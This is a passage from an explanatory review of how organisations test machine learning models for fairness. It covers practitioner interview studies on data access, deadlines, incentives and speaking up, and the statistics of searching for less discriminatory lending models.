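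Some organisations have less access to sensitive data than others. Firms that sell models to other businesses, and consultants who audit them, rarely see sensitive data because their clients hold it. In the United States, hiring teams often get data on race and gender, recorded in the categories of a standard federal form. Lenders there mostly cannot ask about race outside mortgages, so they estimate it instead.

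Estimating people's sex or ethnicity can introduce errors that make gaps harder to detect. A hiring team interviewed by Holstein and colleagues built a tool that guessed both from names and internet addresses, found it unreliable and decided not to use it. A similar tool might wrongly place people from the larger group in the smaller one. If they made up a fifth of the smaller group, and these errors were unrelated to the model's mistakes, the measured rate for that group in the hiring example would fall from 25% to 24%. The apparent gap would shrink from five points to about four, and the employer would need roughly 50% more people to detect it.

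A company may have good reasons not to collect demographic data. Users of one social media platform told its staff they would rather not supply more demographic information because they suspected the platform would use it to decide what not to show them. Andrus and colleagues treat consent and the choice of categories as open questions, and do not argue that companies should simply collect more data. But a company that decides not to record race makes it harder to find out whether its product works worse for some racial groups. The recommender engineers valued a clear refusal from a legal team, which can save weeks of discussion but can also rule out a test.

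### Start-ups and large companies

Most early interviews took place at large technology companies. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people at other organisations, mainly start-ups but also listed companies and a city government. The smallest organisations had fewer than 15 employees. Nearly all the interviewees worried about releasing a biased model, but few had developed a good way to check for bias.

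Lack of money limited how much teams could test. If a team trains a model several times on the same data, each version may have different faults, so large companies often train several and release the best. Among the organisations in this study, only the one most like a large technology company did so. A start-up that analysed videos of dogs could afford to train just one. Whenever it added data and retrained the model, performance dropped unpredictably, so it put off adding more varied examples until users needed them. A start-up that modelled people could save money in the same way, leaving a poorly served group to wait for a model that works for them.

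Pressure from investors could have a similar effect. Some start-ups used accuracy figures to satisfy them, which gave the teams a reason to put off work on the variety of their data. Others relied on a human user to catch the model's mistakes. A health diagnostics start-up called its model's blind spots low risk because a bad result would mean a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 or $60, though Hopkins and Booth remark that the patient might disagree.

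One advantage of small organisations was that individuals generally had more power to make decisions. The chief technology officer of a ten-person firm can decide to run a fairness test immediately, but may have only 100 qualified applicants from the smaller group to run it on. An engineer at a company with a billion users may have ample data, but only four hours a week for fairness work and no control over the launch date.

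Deng and colleagues found in their 2026 review that shortages of staff, time and money had persisted in both start-ups and large companies. Start-ups struggling to survive had little room for responsible AI work (the industry's term for work on fairness, privacy, safety and related concerns). Large companies more often had dedicated teams for it. But companies often assigned their engineers to building models first, and people who took on fairness work beyond their formal jobs reported stress and burnout. These findings don't show whether large or small firms release fairer systems, because the interviews covered working conditions rather than results.

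### Deadlines and repairs

More recent interviews suggest that many teams never set time aside for fairness. Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, interviewed 26 people, most of them in teams of four to 12, about projects in 23 countries. When asked how they weighed fairness against performance, ease of use and deadlines, 16 left it out of the decision. Six treated it as negotiable. One of them would deliver on time and tell the supervisor or customer which fairness problems remained. The other four put fairness first, and some would extend a deadline to protect it.

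Only one of the 26 named lack of time as an obstacle to fairness work, while 12 named problems with data. Data may therefore limit teams more than time does. The low count does not show that teams had enough time, though, because a team that never planned a fairness test will not notice that it has no time for one.

Some interviewees did not know how to assess fairness, and more time alone would not have changed that. Eleven judged fairness using general performance measures, such as accuracy, and one believed a model was fair if it was more than 80% accurate. Boufaied and colleagues did not systematically record company size, so their results cannot show whether small firms were more likely to leave fairness out.

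Programmers use the term "technical debt" for the extra work that a time-saving shortcut creates later. *Preliminary Insights on Industry Practices for Addressing Fairness Debt* (de Souza Santos, de Lima and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to fairness, where a quick choice can make a later correction expensive or impractical and leave other people to bear the harm. The researchers interviewed 22 professionals on four projects. One said their team went back to the research literature to look for a different model while the client kept asking about the software.

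That study did not measure the cost of late repairs, but in other interviews, by Holstein and colleagues, several teams preferred small local fixes, such as blocking certain outputs, because deeper changes might harm the product in ways they could not foresee. Some of these fixes then treated other groups unfairly. A company can therefore pay for a test, find a real gap and still be unable or unwilling to fix it.

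### What automation would leave scarce

In *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers' Perspective*, Voria, Sellitto and colleagues surveyed 155 practitioners about 28 ways to make a system fairer. Respondents rated the effort these methods required as average to high and their use of them as only average. The researchers concluded that developers needed more automation, which should help if effort is the obstacle.

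Respondents searched training data for signs of discrimination fairly often, and more often than they compared several models, even though they rated the search as more work. The ratings therefore do not show that effort alone holds people back. About 50 people rated each method, all describing their own habits.

AI coding agents, which write and run programs with little supervision, could do some of this work. They could write a new metric, calculate it for every group, or work out from old code what an undocumented metric was meant to measure. For an engineer who writes five metrics by hand for each project, that might free a good part of the four hours a week.

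The employer in the example would gain less, because it would still need to know which of its 10,900 applicants were qualified. An agent could read the applications and decide, but the employer would then be checking one model against another, and the two might share a bias. People would still have to assess at least a sample. An agent also cannot give a small firm more applicants or permission to record their race.

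Tests that are easy to run can also create work. If a company checks 1,000 groups at the 5% significance level and no real gap exists in any of them, it should still expect about 50 false alarms. Staff have to find out which alarms reflect real gaps, and someone with authority over the product has to decide what to do about those gaps.

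## How incentives and workplace culture shape fairness work

Suppose a lender's data scientist has the time, data and permission to test a credit model, and she suspects that it rejects too many good borrowers from one group. Applicants will benefit only if she checks her suspicion, tells somebody, and persuades someone with authority to act. What her workplace rewards can affect each step, and how it treats her afterwards affects what she and her colleagues do next time.

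For a company to fix a bias in its products, its staff must notice it, raise it, and get a manager to act. If, hypothetically, each step succeeded half the time, the company would fix one bias in eight. Better software may change little, because even if a new fairness toolkit let staff notice every bias, the company would still fix only one in four.

### "No concerns for this project"

Most early interview studies recruited people who already cared about fairness. In *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* ("RAI" stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied the larger number who do not champion it. In 2023 they spent about 22 hours observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training materials and coached staff in using them.

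The effort had little effect. In the project meetings that the governance team joined, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template and filled in only the part about data sources, which helped with her immediate task. Another team completed its templates after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied. One data scientist, when the researchers asked about possible concerns, immediately said the project had none.

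Nahar and colleagues suspect that news coverage is partly to blame. Stories about biased AI mostly concern race and gender, so people whose projects involve neither may assume they have no fairness problems to check for. The researchers observed the teams but did not test their models, so they cannot rule out that some of these people were right.

An interview study of engineers at start-ups, large technology companies, financial firms and universities seems to be evidence against this. In *Structural Barriers to the Ethical Agency of Engineers*, Vlasceanu and Collins (2026) report that every participant was aware of ethical problems but unable to act on them, a condition they call "ethical awareness without ethical agency".

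The two findings can both be true if people recognise a problem in general but miss it in their own work. *RAI Advocacy* (Duran, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2025) describes interviews with 22 people who champion responsible AI, nearly all at large technology companies. These advocates often met colleague​s who knew the principles but could not see how they applied to a particular product. An engineer may know that hiring models can discriminate but see no such risk in software that schedules lift repairs. Yet, in an example from Nahar and colleagues, a model that prioritises busy lifts could keep postponing repairs to the one that a disabled employee depends on.

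### Launches, metrics and reorganisations

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens after somebody notices a problem. It draws on interviews with 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The paper explains their accounts using *decoupling*, a sociological term for a lasting gap between an organisation's stated policy and its daily practice. For example, a head teacher may introduce a policy to improve lessons but seldom be in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it.

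Decoupling can also persist when everyone follows a policy that does little to achieve its purpose. A company could hold a fairness review for every product without making any product fairer. Ali and colleagues expect this in AI ethics because the results are hard to measure and the demand for them comes largely from outside the firm.

Hardly anyone in these companies opposed fairness in principle. Interviewees found engineers and product managers mostly agreeable, but had trouble when a recommendation required giving something up. Ali and colleagues identify three barriers.

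The first was the product launch. Leaders set release dates to beat investors' expectations, and product managers controlled the time and staff. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff only after training a model, when any major change would delay the launch. One former engineer said that no vice-president was willing to get in the way of somebody else's launch. Ethics staff had better experiences when they joined at the design stage, which is consistent with what the recommender engineers told Yan and colleagues.

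Performance metrics were another barrier. Companies make decisions based on a few headline figures, such as revenue or monthly users, and fairness was rarely one of them. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving harmful activity alone would lose the company more money than slowing it down. He never saw evidence that strong, and the company's data systems were little help in finding it. Without such proof, the company kept pursuing engagement. Some product teams also assumed that fairness work would make their models less accurate, but an ethics worker who often heard this worry had not found it to be true.

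Frequent reorganisations made both problems worse. The same intern had three bosses in three months and could not find out what colleagues had already tried. Ethics staff had little formal authority and relied on personal relationships to get anything done, so they lost a lot when a company reorganised its teams.

These accounts come largely from people who work on responsible AI, who may underrate their colleagues' reasons for turning down their advice. Only four interviewees worked in machine learning without a focus on responsible AI. One of them, a director, said he had never needed his company's fairness team because problems "rarely surface", although academics had criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Of the six who replied, only one had heard of a responsible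 AI team at their company. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some product managers ignore ethics staff because they do not know such staff exist.

### What it costs to speak up

An engineer who delays a launch to investigate a bias may miss the targets her company judges her by, while the benefit goes to applicants she will never meet. Ali and colleagues call this the individualisation of risk. The companies they studied had no reliable process for stopping a harmful product, so someone had to volunteer to object.

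One interviewee had started his company's work on AI ethics and later left. He expected to be the person who found a serious problem close to a launch, and he saw no protection if he had to become a whistleblower. He also said ethics workers were often too junior to be deciding whether to stop a product.

The risk could be greater for people from marginalised groups. A woman of colour told Ali and colleagues that those most committed to the work had often experienced discrimination themselves, and that she had to respond diplomatically to hostile criticism. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google made headlines in 2020. An advocate in Duran and colleagues' study, who grew up in East Africa, prepared a business case for an executive, arguing that customers cared about the issue. The executive took it as an accusation that the technology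 was racist and kept returning to race.

Duran and colleagues link such experiences to what organisational researchers call the "moral mum effect", the reluctance of employees to voice ethical objections. Junior staff find it harder to overcome, and leaders can weaken it by raising ethical questions themselves.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had at some time kept quiet in a meeting about safety, capability or accuracy because speaking up felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% named fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing company shares. The survey is weak evidence of how common silence about fairness is, because the question did not mention fairness and the 82% includes anyone who kept quiet even once. The reported fears also do not prove that companies penalise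 workers who speak up.

Engineers may also keep quiet because they doubt that speaking up will help. Duran and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Widder and colleagues as one of several that found too few incentives for responsible AI work. Vlasceanu and Collins give five reasons why their engineers' concerns did not affect products:

- Many engineers worked far from the people who used their systems.
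- Companies handed ethics over to tools and checkboxes.
- Leaders rewarded speed over rigour.
- Commercial pressure wore down engineers' motivation over time.
- Engineers had to make ethical judgements without the training for them.

In the University of Manchester's press statement *AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (2026), the lead researcher says that raising concerns "costs you professionally". She argues that companies have to change the conditions in which engineers work, and that training individuals harder will not solve the problem. Training may still be part of the remedy, since the lack of it is one of the five reasons. Every participant described the same predicament, so the study has no contrasting group of engineers who could act on their concerns and cannot show which of the five reasons matters most. The researchers plan a larger survey.

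### Borrowing authority

Staff who lack authority can sometimes borrow it. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) held interviews and workshops with 23 practitioners who had worked on fairness at 17 companies. The paper describes two kinds of effort, *bridging* and *piggybacking*.

Bridging means helping colleagues from different professions understand one another. Data scientists in the study tended to judge a model by its outputs, while designers and product managers knew more about customers' complaints but could not easily turn them into a test. One product manager went through false positive and false negative rates with everyone at regular team meetings, so that each fairness requirement from the product side came with instructions for the engineers. A machine learning engineer at a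 small consultancy wrote an introduction to fairness in her spare time, and the firm later gave it to all new employees.

Piggybacking means attaching fairness to something the company already supports. One data scientist's employer had repeatedly rejected a fairness checklist, but it required every product team to complete a ten-question privacy assessment before launch. The data scientist and a teammate added fairness questions to that form, so they no longer had to persuade anybody to answer them. People from other teams then began asking to work on fairness too.

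This tactic depends on a strong existing process that fairness work can join. Everyone in the study who used privacy reviews in this way worked for a company with at least 25,000 employees. The data scientist also doubted that the arrangement could last, and wanted the company to examine where privacy and fairness conflict. For example, a privacy reviewer may object to recording details, such as race, that a fairness test requires.

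Other practitioners relied on engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored model features from 1 to 10 and gave low marks to any that lacked a fairness or explainability analysis, because engineers "don't like low scores". This scoring rewards a team for doing the analysis, whatever the analysis finds. Another product manager used fairness metrics to win over data scientists but admitted that the numbers left out much of what fairness meant.

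The advocates in Duran and colleagues' study also chose their words carefully. Some avoided the phrase "responsible AI" and talked about good design or better products. One showed executives a table of about 50 rows, all red, in a format they already used to track progress, and the executives asked how to improve it. Formal rules also helped. One advocate described a review committee that could stop a product from shipping if it fell below a minimum standard. But many advocates preferred not to invoke policy if persuasion might work.

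For *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked, or had recently worked, on AI ethics at technology companies. The interviewees had often set up release procedures, documentation and reusable tools, but the researchers found a significant gap between these practices and changes to products. Product teams responded best when an ethical concern looked like a legal risk or a product defect.

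Some kinds of unfairness look like neither a compliance problem nor a quality problem. The university discount model that Passi and Barocas discuss could predict perfectly and still move scholarship money from poor students to richer ones. If the practice is lawful and profitable, an advocate who can talk only about compliance and quality has no case against it. The legal argument also becomes less persuasive when regulators loosen their rules, as the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau did when it removed disparate impact from its lending regulation.

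### Work that nobody counts

Participants told Deng and colleagues that most of their organisations left fairness out of annual employee evaluations. Participants' coworkers also underestimated the work. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether the team had already done that and had the answer.

Of the 22 advocates Duran and colleagues studied, only eight had responsible AI in their job descriptions. The others did this work on top of their jobs, six of them as volunteers who formally trained or advised product teams. One advocate complained that leaders might say they loved responsible AI, but they left it out of the company's objectives and gave people little recognition for it. Another said that repeatedly having requests for resources turned down "hurts your self-esteem". Advocates with formal roles described similar frustration, and several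 people doubted that they could continue.

Malone-Gawu's doctoral dissertation, *Beyond the Algorithm* (2025), reports on interviews with nine practitioners. They often had to justify attention to fairness in workplaces that ran on deadlines, budgets and performance metrics, and their early intentions to design responsibly weakened as projects went on.

Tired advocates have to choose where to direct their effort. One advocate told Duran and colleagues how draining it was to work with people who did not care, and so now concentrated on those who did. Ali and colleagues also found ethics workers who sometimes gave up entirely on indifferent teams. As a result, the teams least likely to look for unfairness may also get the least help in finding it. Neither study compared the products of the two kinds of team, so this risk is plausible but unmeasured.

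A company could reward fairness work by including it in performance targets, as Deng and colleagues suggest, though they warn that fairness is hard to reduce to a number. If a lender promotes staff for narrowing a gap between groups, the staff have a reason to choose a gap that is easy to narrow. Rewarding them for finding and reporting problems would avoid some of this, because they would gain nothing by making a problem look small.

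According to Nahar and colleagues, fairness work depended heavily on self-appointed advocates around 2020, but many companies now formally assign it to staff. Formal assignment does not always bring authority. All Tech Is Human's *The Structural Failures Thwarting Responsible AI Development* argues that the ethics positions that remain are increasingly temporary advisory contracts, whose holders cannot influence how companies build their systems. Duran and colleagues note that they conducted their interviews when the US policy climate favoured responsible AI, and that advocacy may look different in companies eager to follow political change.

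### What culture does to a checklist

Duran and colleagues use the phrase "passionate individual advocates" for the people who keep fairness work going. They take it from a 2020 study in which Madaio and colleagues designed fairness checklists with practitioners. A mandatory checklist should make the work less dependent on such advocates, because everyone has to complete it. Checklists have become common since that study, but so has the complaint that staff treat them as paperwork. Nahar and colleagues quote a participant in a study by Balayn and colleagues who said fairness was "just a small checkbox" for many companies and that people sometimes ticked it without any question.

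The same form and software can work well or badly, depending on whether anyone has the time, knowledge and standing to question the team's answers. Suppose a team at a small employer has to report whether it has compared error rates across groups. It runs a fairness toolkit on its 100 qualified applicants from the smaller group, finds no significant difference and ticks "yes". As the earlier calculation showed, a test this small would probably miss a gap of five percentage points. One company might file the form without question, while in another a reviewer might ask how many people the test covered and send the team back for more data.

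The people Ali and colleagues interviewed had mixed feelings about checklists. They did not expect a form to fix a product, but thought it could alert expert reviewers, who would then talk to the team. A small minority worked at companies that required an impact assessment at the start of a project and sent sensitive cases to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the system and said it caught problems that others might have missed.

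Nahar and colleagues tried to make people engage with the form itself. They built a program that asks practitioners to describe their machine learning system and then writes short stories about the harm the system might do. A language model first lists the people the system could affect, including some its builders might overlook, and combines them with several types of harm. It then rewrites the stories to make them more surprising and concrete, and selects the most severe. The researchers call the results "sticky stories".

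Researchers tested sticky stories on 29 practitioners, most of them not advocates, who worked through an assessment modelled on one from Microsoft. Those who saw sticky stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as those who saw ordinary generated stories, and found five times as many new categories of harm. So a company may be able to get indifferent staff to notice more harms without changing what it pays or promotes them for.

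The experiment measured attention and signs of reflection during the exercise, which are only early steps between suspecting a harm and fixing it. The researchers acknowledge that lasting changes of mind would take much longer to observe. A participant who thought of a new harm might still have kept quiet about it at the next project meeting. The program also selects stories for severity rather than likelihood, so it could draw attention to a dramatic but unlikely harm and away from a common one, such as a slightly higher error rate for thousands of applicants.

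### Whether "culture" explains anything

A sceptic may object that "culture" is too vague to explain anything. If an unfair product is the only evidence of a bad culture, it is circular to say that the culture caused the unfairness. The claim becomes testable when it refers to things that an outsider could check before seeing the product. The studies supply several candidates, although their evidence for most of them consists of what people said in interviews:

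| Observable marker | Evidence in these studies | What company records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion and appraisal criteria | Practitioners' accounts in Ali and colleagues, Deng and colleagues and Duran and colleagues | Whether fairness work appears in appraisals, and how often people who do it win promotion |
| Launch targets | Accounts in Ali and colleagues; meetings observed by Nahar and colleagues | How often a fairness finding delayed or changed a launch |
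| Use of required forms | Behaviour observed by Nahar and colleagues | Whether teams completed forms before or after the main design decisions |
| Treatment of people who raise problems | Personal accounts in Ali and colleagues and Duran and colleagues; fears in the survey reported by Mousicos | Later pay, promotions and departures, compared with similar colleagues |

None of these studies used personnel records to measure promotions or penalties. Nahar and colleagues came closest to direct measurement because they watched what staff did with the templates, but only at one organisation. The accounts agree across many companies, so they are unlikely to describe only a few bad employers. They may share a bias, though, since most participants had chosen to work on fairness and wanted more support for it.

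Even accurate records of bias reports can be hard to interpret. If staff at one company report 40 possible biases a year and staff at another report five, the first company may have a more open culture or worse products. Researchers could investigate by planting the same known bias in a test model at both companies and counting how many people notice it, report it and get an answer. They could also follow a company that changes its promotion criteria in some divisions before others. If reports rose first in the divisions with the new criteria, and the fairness gaps in their released models then shrank faster than elsewhere, researchers could examine promotion criteria as a specific possible cause, rather than workplace culture in general.

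## What management decides: launches, search budgets and acceptable losses

Suppose the lender's data scientist has persuaded her director that a new credit model refuses too many good borrowers from one group. The director can postpone or cancel the launch. He can pay the team to build and test other models. If the best of them is a little less accurate or profitable, he can accept the loss and use it. "Management support" is vague, but an outsider can check whether a manager used these three powers.

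These powers depend on one another. A delay achieves little if the team has no budget to try anything new, and a search wastes money if nobody will release a model that scores even slightly worse than the original.

### Companies that wait for bad press

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019 about how their employers organised responsible AI work. The interviewees included product managers, lawyers, engineers and policy staff, and 21 of them lived in the United States. Fourteen worked alone on their initiatives. Eleven volunteered for the work on top of their official jobs. The other 15 had official responsible AI roles, which eight had come to from outside the organisation and seven from other posts within it.

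The researchers grouped what they heard under four questions that every organisation has to answer. For each question, they distinguished the most common practice, a newer practice that a few organisations had adopted, and the future that interviewees hoped for:

| Question | Most common | Emerging | Hoped for |
|---|---|---|---|
| When and how do we act? | After pressure from the press or regulators | Reviews that look for problems early | Company-wide methods for anticipating risks |
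| How do we measure success? | Poorly informed arguments about lost performance | Company-wide measures for responsible AI projects | Results that include effects on society |
| What internal structures do we rely on? | Unclear roles, so work falls through the cracks | Support added to existing structures | Responsibility built into all product work |
| How do we resolve tensions? | Staff incentives conflict with the stated mission | Rigid incentives discourage staff from tackling known problems | Decisions that follow the organisation's values |

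A company at the reactive end acts when outsiders force it to. Some interviewees took advantage of this by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, the news organisation that examined COMPAS, found out about a problem. In several cases, a company created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models already on their way to release, work that an anticipatory company would have funded from the start.

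The middle column is not always a step towards the right-hand one. On the fourth question, some organisations had moved decisions from individuals to company-wide processes, but these still rewarded the wrong things, such as complicated technical solutions nobody needed. Rakova and colleagues warn that this kind of change can lead a company away from the future its staff want.

Few of the interviewees seem to have held any of the director's three powers. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team said that more senior people made the decisions and that it was hard to get ethical concerns across to managers. Others reported that leaders expected "magic", an easy fix that might not exist. Some tried to win a budget by arguing that problems are much cheaper to fix before launch than afterwards.

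The study is good evidence of what people doing this work lacked in 2019, but weaker evidence of what would help them. The researchers found interviewees through their own contacts and people those contacts recommended, and they had only written notes from the 15 interviews they did not record. The right-hand column describes hopes, and nobody has yet observed whether a company that met all of them would release fairer systems.

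### The power to say no

Rakova and colleagues also held a workshop at a machine learning conference. They gave 13 groups of four to six people a description of an AI company with the common practices in the table, and asked what might improve it. Several groups thought the company should first decide whether an AI system was appropriate at all, and stop work if it was not. They recommended giving people at many levels a veto that no other consideration could overrule. Those with a veto would include employees with whistleblower protection, multidisciplinary internal committees, and outside investors and board members.

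Giving several reviewers a veto blocks more harmful products, but also more sound ones. Suppose five reviewers examine every product, and each would block 30% of the harmful ones and, by mistake, 5% of the sound ones. If they judge independently, together they will block 83% of the harmful products (1 − 0.7⁵) and 23% of the sound ones (1 − 0.95⁵). Real reviewers are unlikely to be independent, because they often read the same test report. If a gap between groups is missing from the report, all five may overlook it. Extra vetoes therefore help most when their holders have different information, as a customer complaints manager and a data scientist might.

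A veto can also keep a less fair system in use. If a lender's committee blocks a new model with an adverse impact ratio of 0.75, the lender will probably keep using the old one, which may have a ratio of 0.65. The committee needs to compare the new model with the one the lender would otherwise use. It could also delay the release until the team has looked for a better model, which gives the team a reason to search.

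The workshop groups saw that their proposals depended on one another. For example, a meeting where staff can criticise the company's plans is of little use unless they feel safe enough to speak. The participants were a highly self-selected group interested in responsible AI and were discussing an imaginary company, so their recommendations are untested.

### Equally accurate models with different gaps

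A search for a fairer model can often find one that is no less accurate. Suppose two credit models each wrongly refuse 100 good borrowers in a test and are otherwise equally accurate. One refuses 80 women and 20 men, while the other refuses 50 of each. A team that compares only overall accuracy has no reason to prefer either.

Different models can perform about equally well on the same task, which researchers call *model multiplicity*. It arises because many training choices change the model but barely affect its accuracy, such as which records and inputs to use and where a random process starts. In *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) treat two models as equivalent if their performance differs by no more than a set amount. They argue that when a model shows a gap between groups, an equivalent model with a smaller gap, called a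 *less discriminatory algorithm*, almost always exists. Because a team is unlikely to find one by accident, they want the law to require a reasonable search from businesses that use models in lending, hiring and housing.

Much of the search can take little extra work, because developers already train and compare many candidate models to find the most accurate and can add a fairness metric to that comparison. Collecting new data or new facts about each applicant costs more, but the gain in accuracy may cover the expense. A team can sometimes change what a model predicts without collecting new data. In one study of US tax records, models that predicted how much money an audit would recover had less disparate impact than models that predicted whether there was fraud.

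Black, Koepke and colleagues also explain why a search may find only a small improvement. A very accurate model makes few mistakes, so there are few to redistribute between groups. Nobody knows in advance which change to a model will help most, and a thorough search may cost more than a firm is willing or able to spend.

A manager may also object that if one group really does repay less often, equal approval rates must reduce accuracy. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that this is true only above a certain level of accuracy. They score a model by U, the share of good borrowers it approves minus λ times the share of bad borrowers it approves, where λ reflects how much the lender minds bad loans. A perfect model scores 1. An equally good model with no gap in approval rates can exist as long as the original scores no more than

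U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] × (BR₁ − BR₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people who would repay and who would default, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the groups' repayment rates, where BR₁ is higher.

In the loan example near the start, 800 of 1,000 people in group A and 600 of 1,000 in group B would repay. With λ = 1, the limit is 1 − (1,000/1,400) × 0.2 = 0.86, because a lender with perfect foresight could equalise approvals by refusing 200 good borrowers from group A, or 14% of all good borrowers. The model in that example approved 76% of good borrowers and 22% of bad ones, so it scored 0.54. That is below the limit, so the difference in repayment does not rule out an equally useful model with equal approval rates.

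The theorem assumes that the lender can choose any decision rule, including one that decides some cases at random. Laufer and colleagues caution that a rule may exist that no realistic training process could find. The argument shows that a manager cannot refuse to search by claiming that no better rule is possible.

### Deciding how much accuracy to give up

Suppose the search finds a slightly less accurate candidate. The lender measures accuracy by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen good borrower higher than a randomly chosen bad one. AUC is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a model that ranks every pair correctly.

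| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.780 | 0.775 |
| Approval rate, first group | 60% | 59% |
| Approval rate, second group | 42% | 48% |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Out of 1,000 pairs of one good and one bad borrower, model A ranks 780 correctly and model B ranks 775, giving AUCs of 0.780 and 0.775. The lender's choice depends on its performance tolerance, the loss in AUC it will accept for a fairer model. With zero tolerance, it keeps A. With a tolerance of 1%, it can accept any AUC down to 0.772, so it can use B. It would then approve 60 more people per 1,000 in the second group and ten fewer per 1,000 in the first. Total approvals would rise only if the second group made up more than a seventh of applicants.

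Even a 1% limit can be interpreted in more than one way. B's AUC is 0.6% lower than A's, which is within the limit. But a model that guesses at random already scores 0.5, so a risk officer could argue that only the improvement over guessing counts. A improves on guessing by 0.280 and B by 0.275, a loss of 1.8%, which exceeds the limit. A manager who has already seen the candidates can choose the definition that gives the result he prefers, so the lender should decide both the limit and how to measure the loss before the search begins.

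AUC is also a poor guide to profit because it measures ranking at every cutoff, while the lender uses only one. B could earn the lender more than A if its extra ranking mistakes involve people the lender would refuse anyway, or less if it approves more people who default. Those defaults would hurt the borrowers too. Before choosing, the director should ask how many of the 60 extra borrowers are likely to repay.

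A disagreement of this kind ended a search for a less discriminatory model at Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess loan applicants. Upstart had voluntarily let an independent monitor examine its model for discrimination. Black, Koepke and colleagues recount that the monitor found significantly lower approval rates for Black applicants than for non-Hispanic white ones. The monitor then tried every combination of the model's existing inputs, adjusted its training settings, and found several alternative models with smaller gaps.

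The monitor had to decide which of these alternative models performed well enough. It reasoned that an alternative served Upstart's purpose about as well as the original if its score fell within the range of statistical uncertainty in Upstart's own performance measure. Upstart replied that this approach would "unacceptably compromise the accuracy of its models" and declined to adopt it. The search had taken most of two years, and Upstart had changed its model before the monitor could recommend an alternative.

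The monitor's standard is reasonable but can be generous. If the invented lender tests A on 2,000 applicants and 400 default, chance alone makes A's AUC uncertain by at least 0.02 in either direction, so B would easily qualify, as would a model with an AUC of 0.765. A lender with fewer test records would have a wider range and would have to treat still weaker models as equivalent. Running both models on the same applicants and measuring the difference directly would be more precise. The case shows that even a successful search may change nothing if a company and its examiner have not agreed on a tolerance beforehand.

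### How long to keep searching

Suppose that one candidate in 200 is at least as good as B, and that each new candidate is an independent draw. The chance of finding at least one in n tries is 1 − (199/200)ⁿ:

| Candidates trained | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10% |
| 200 | 63% |
| 600 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

A team with a budget for 20 tries will probably report that it searched and found no fairer model. The report would be true, but it would be weak evidence that none exists. A better search method can help as much as a bigger budget. If changing the inputs as well as retraining raised the chance of success on each try to one in 20, the team would have a 64% chance of finding a fairer model within 20 tries.

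Somebody still has to decide when to stop. Critics of a duty to search have complained that it could go on for ever, because one more model might always be better. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, answer with a stopping rule. The firm states what it costs to train another model, c, and what it would pay to reduce the gap by one unit, b. It stops when

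b × (expected reduction in the gap from one more model) ≤ c

The firm does not know the expected reduction, so Hays and colleagues calculate an upper limit for it from the number of models already trained. After t models, the firm can be 95% confident that the chance of the next one beating the best so far is at most

1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

The chance that the next model narrows the gap is at most about 7% after 100 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best model so far has a gap of 11 percentage points, as B does, the next can reduce it by at most 11. The expected reduction is therefore at most 0.8 points after 100 models and 0.1 points after 1,000. This limit holds however often the lender checks it, so the lender can track it during the search and show it to a court or to its own compliance staff.

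Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets about income, employment and mortgages, using three common types of model. The largest and smallest gaps among retrained models often differed by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. After about 60 models, each additional model reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percentage point on average. Computing cost about $165 for roughly four million models.

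A commercial lender's figures would probably differ, because these models were trained on samples of 3,000 records and a lender may have hundreds of thousands or millions. Hays and colleagues expect retrained models to be more alike when datasets are larger, so each extra model would bring a smaller gain and cost more.

Whether an expected gain of a few hundredths of a point is worth pursuing depends on the price. In the invented example, each try has a one in 200 chance of cutting the gap from 18 points to 11, an expected gain of 0.035 points. The lender would need 200 tries on average to remove those seven points. If training and checking each candidate costs $50, that comes to $10,000, or about $1,400 a point. This might be cheap for a large bank but not for a lender with six staff. If a bank that knew these odds stopped after 20 tries, its decision would imply that it valued a point at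 less than that. Hays and colleagues suggest using their method in a similar way, to infer from a firm's decision to stop how much it values a smaller gap.

Their certificate covers only repetitions of one training process. Even if it shows that a thousand more runs would be pointless, a different target or better data might still help. A firm could then reasonably move its budget from retraining to those changes.

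Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model of a given quality is *NP-hard*, so no known method can solve every large case quickly. But they also show that a firm with full information about its applicants could efficiently find a model very close to the best. A manager can fairly refuse to promise the least discriminatory model, but can't use this difficulty as an excuse for not looking for a better one.

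A long search can also make a model look fairer than it is. If a team tests 1,000 models on the same applicants, the smallest measured gap will be partly due to luck. Laufer and colleagues give the extreme example of a rule that approves exactly those applicants who repaid in the old records and everyone in the new records. The rule is perfectly accurate on the old records and has no gap on the new ones, but no lender could use it.

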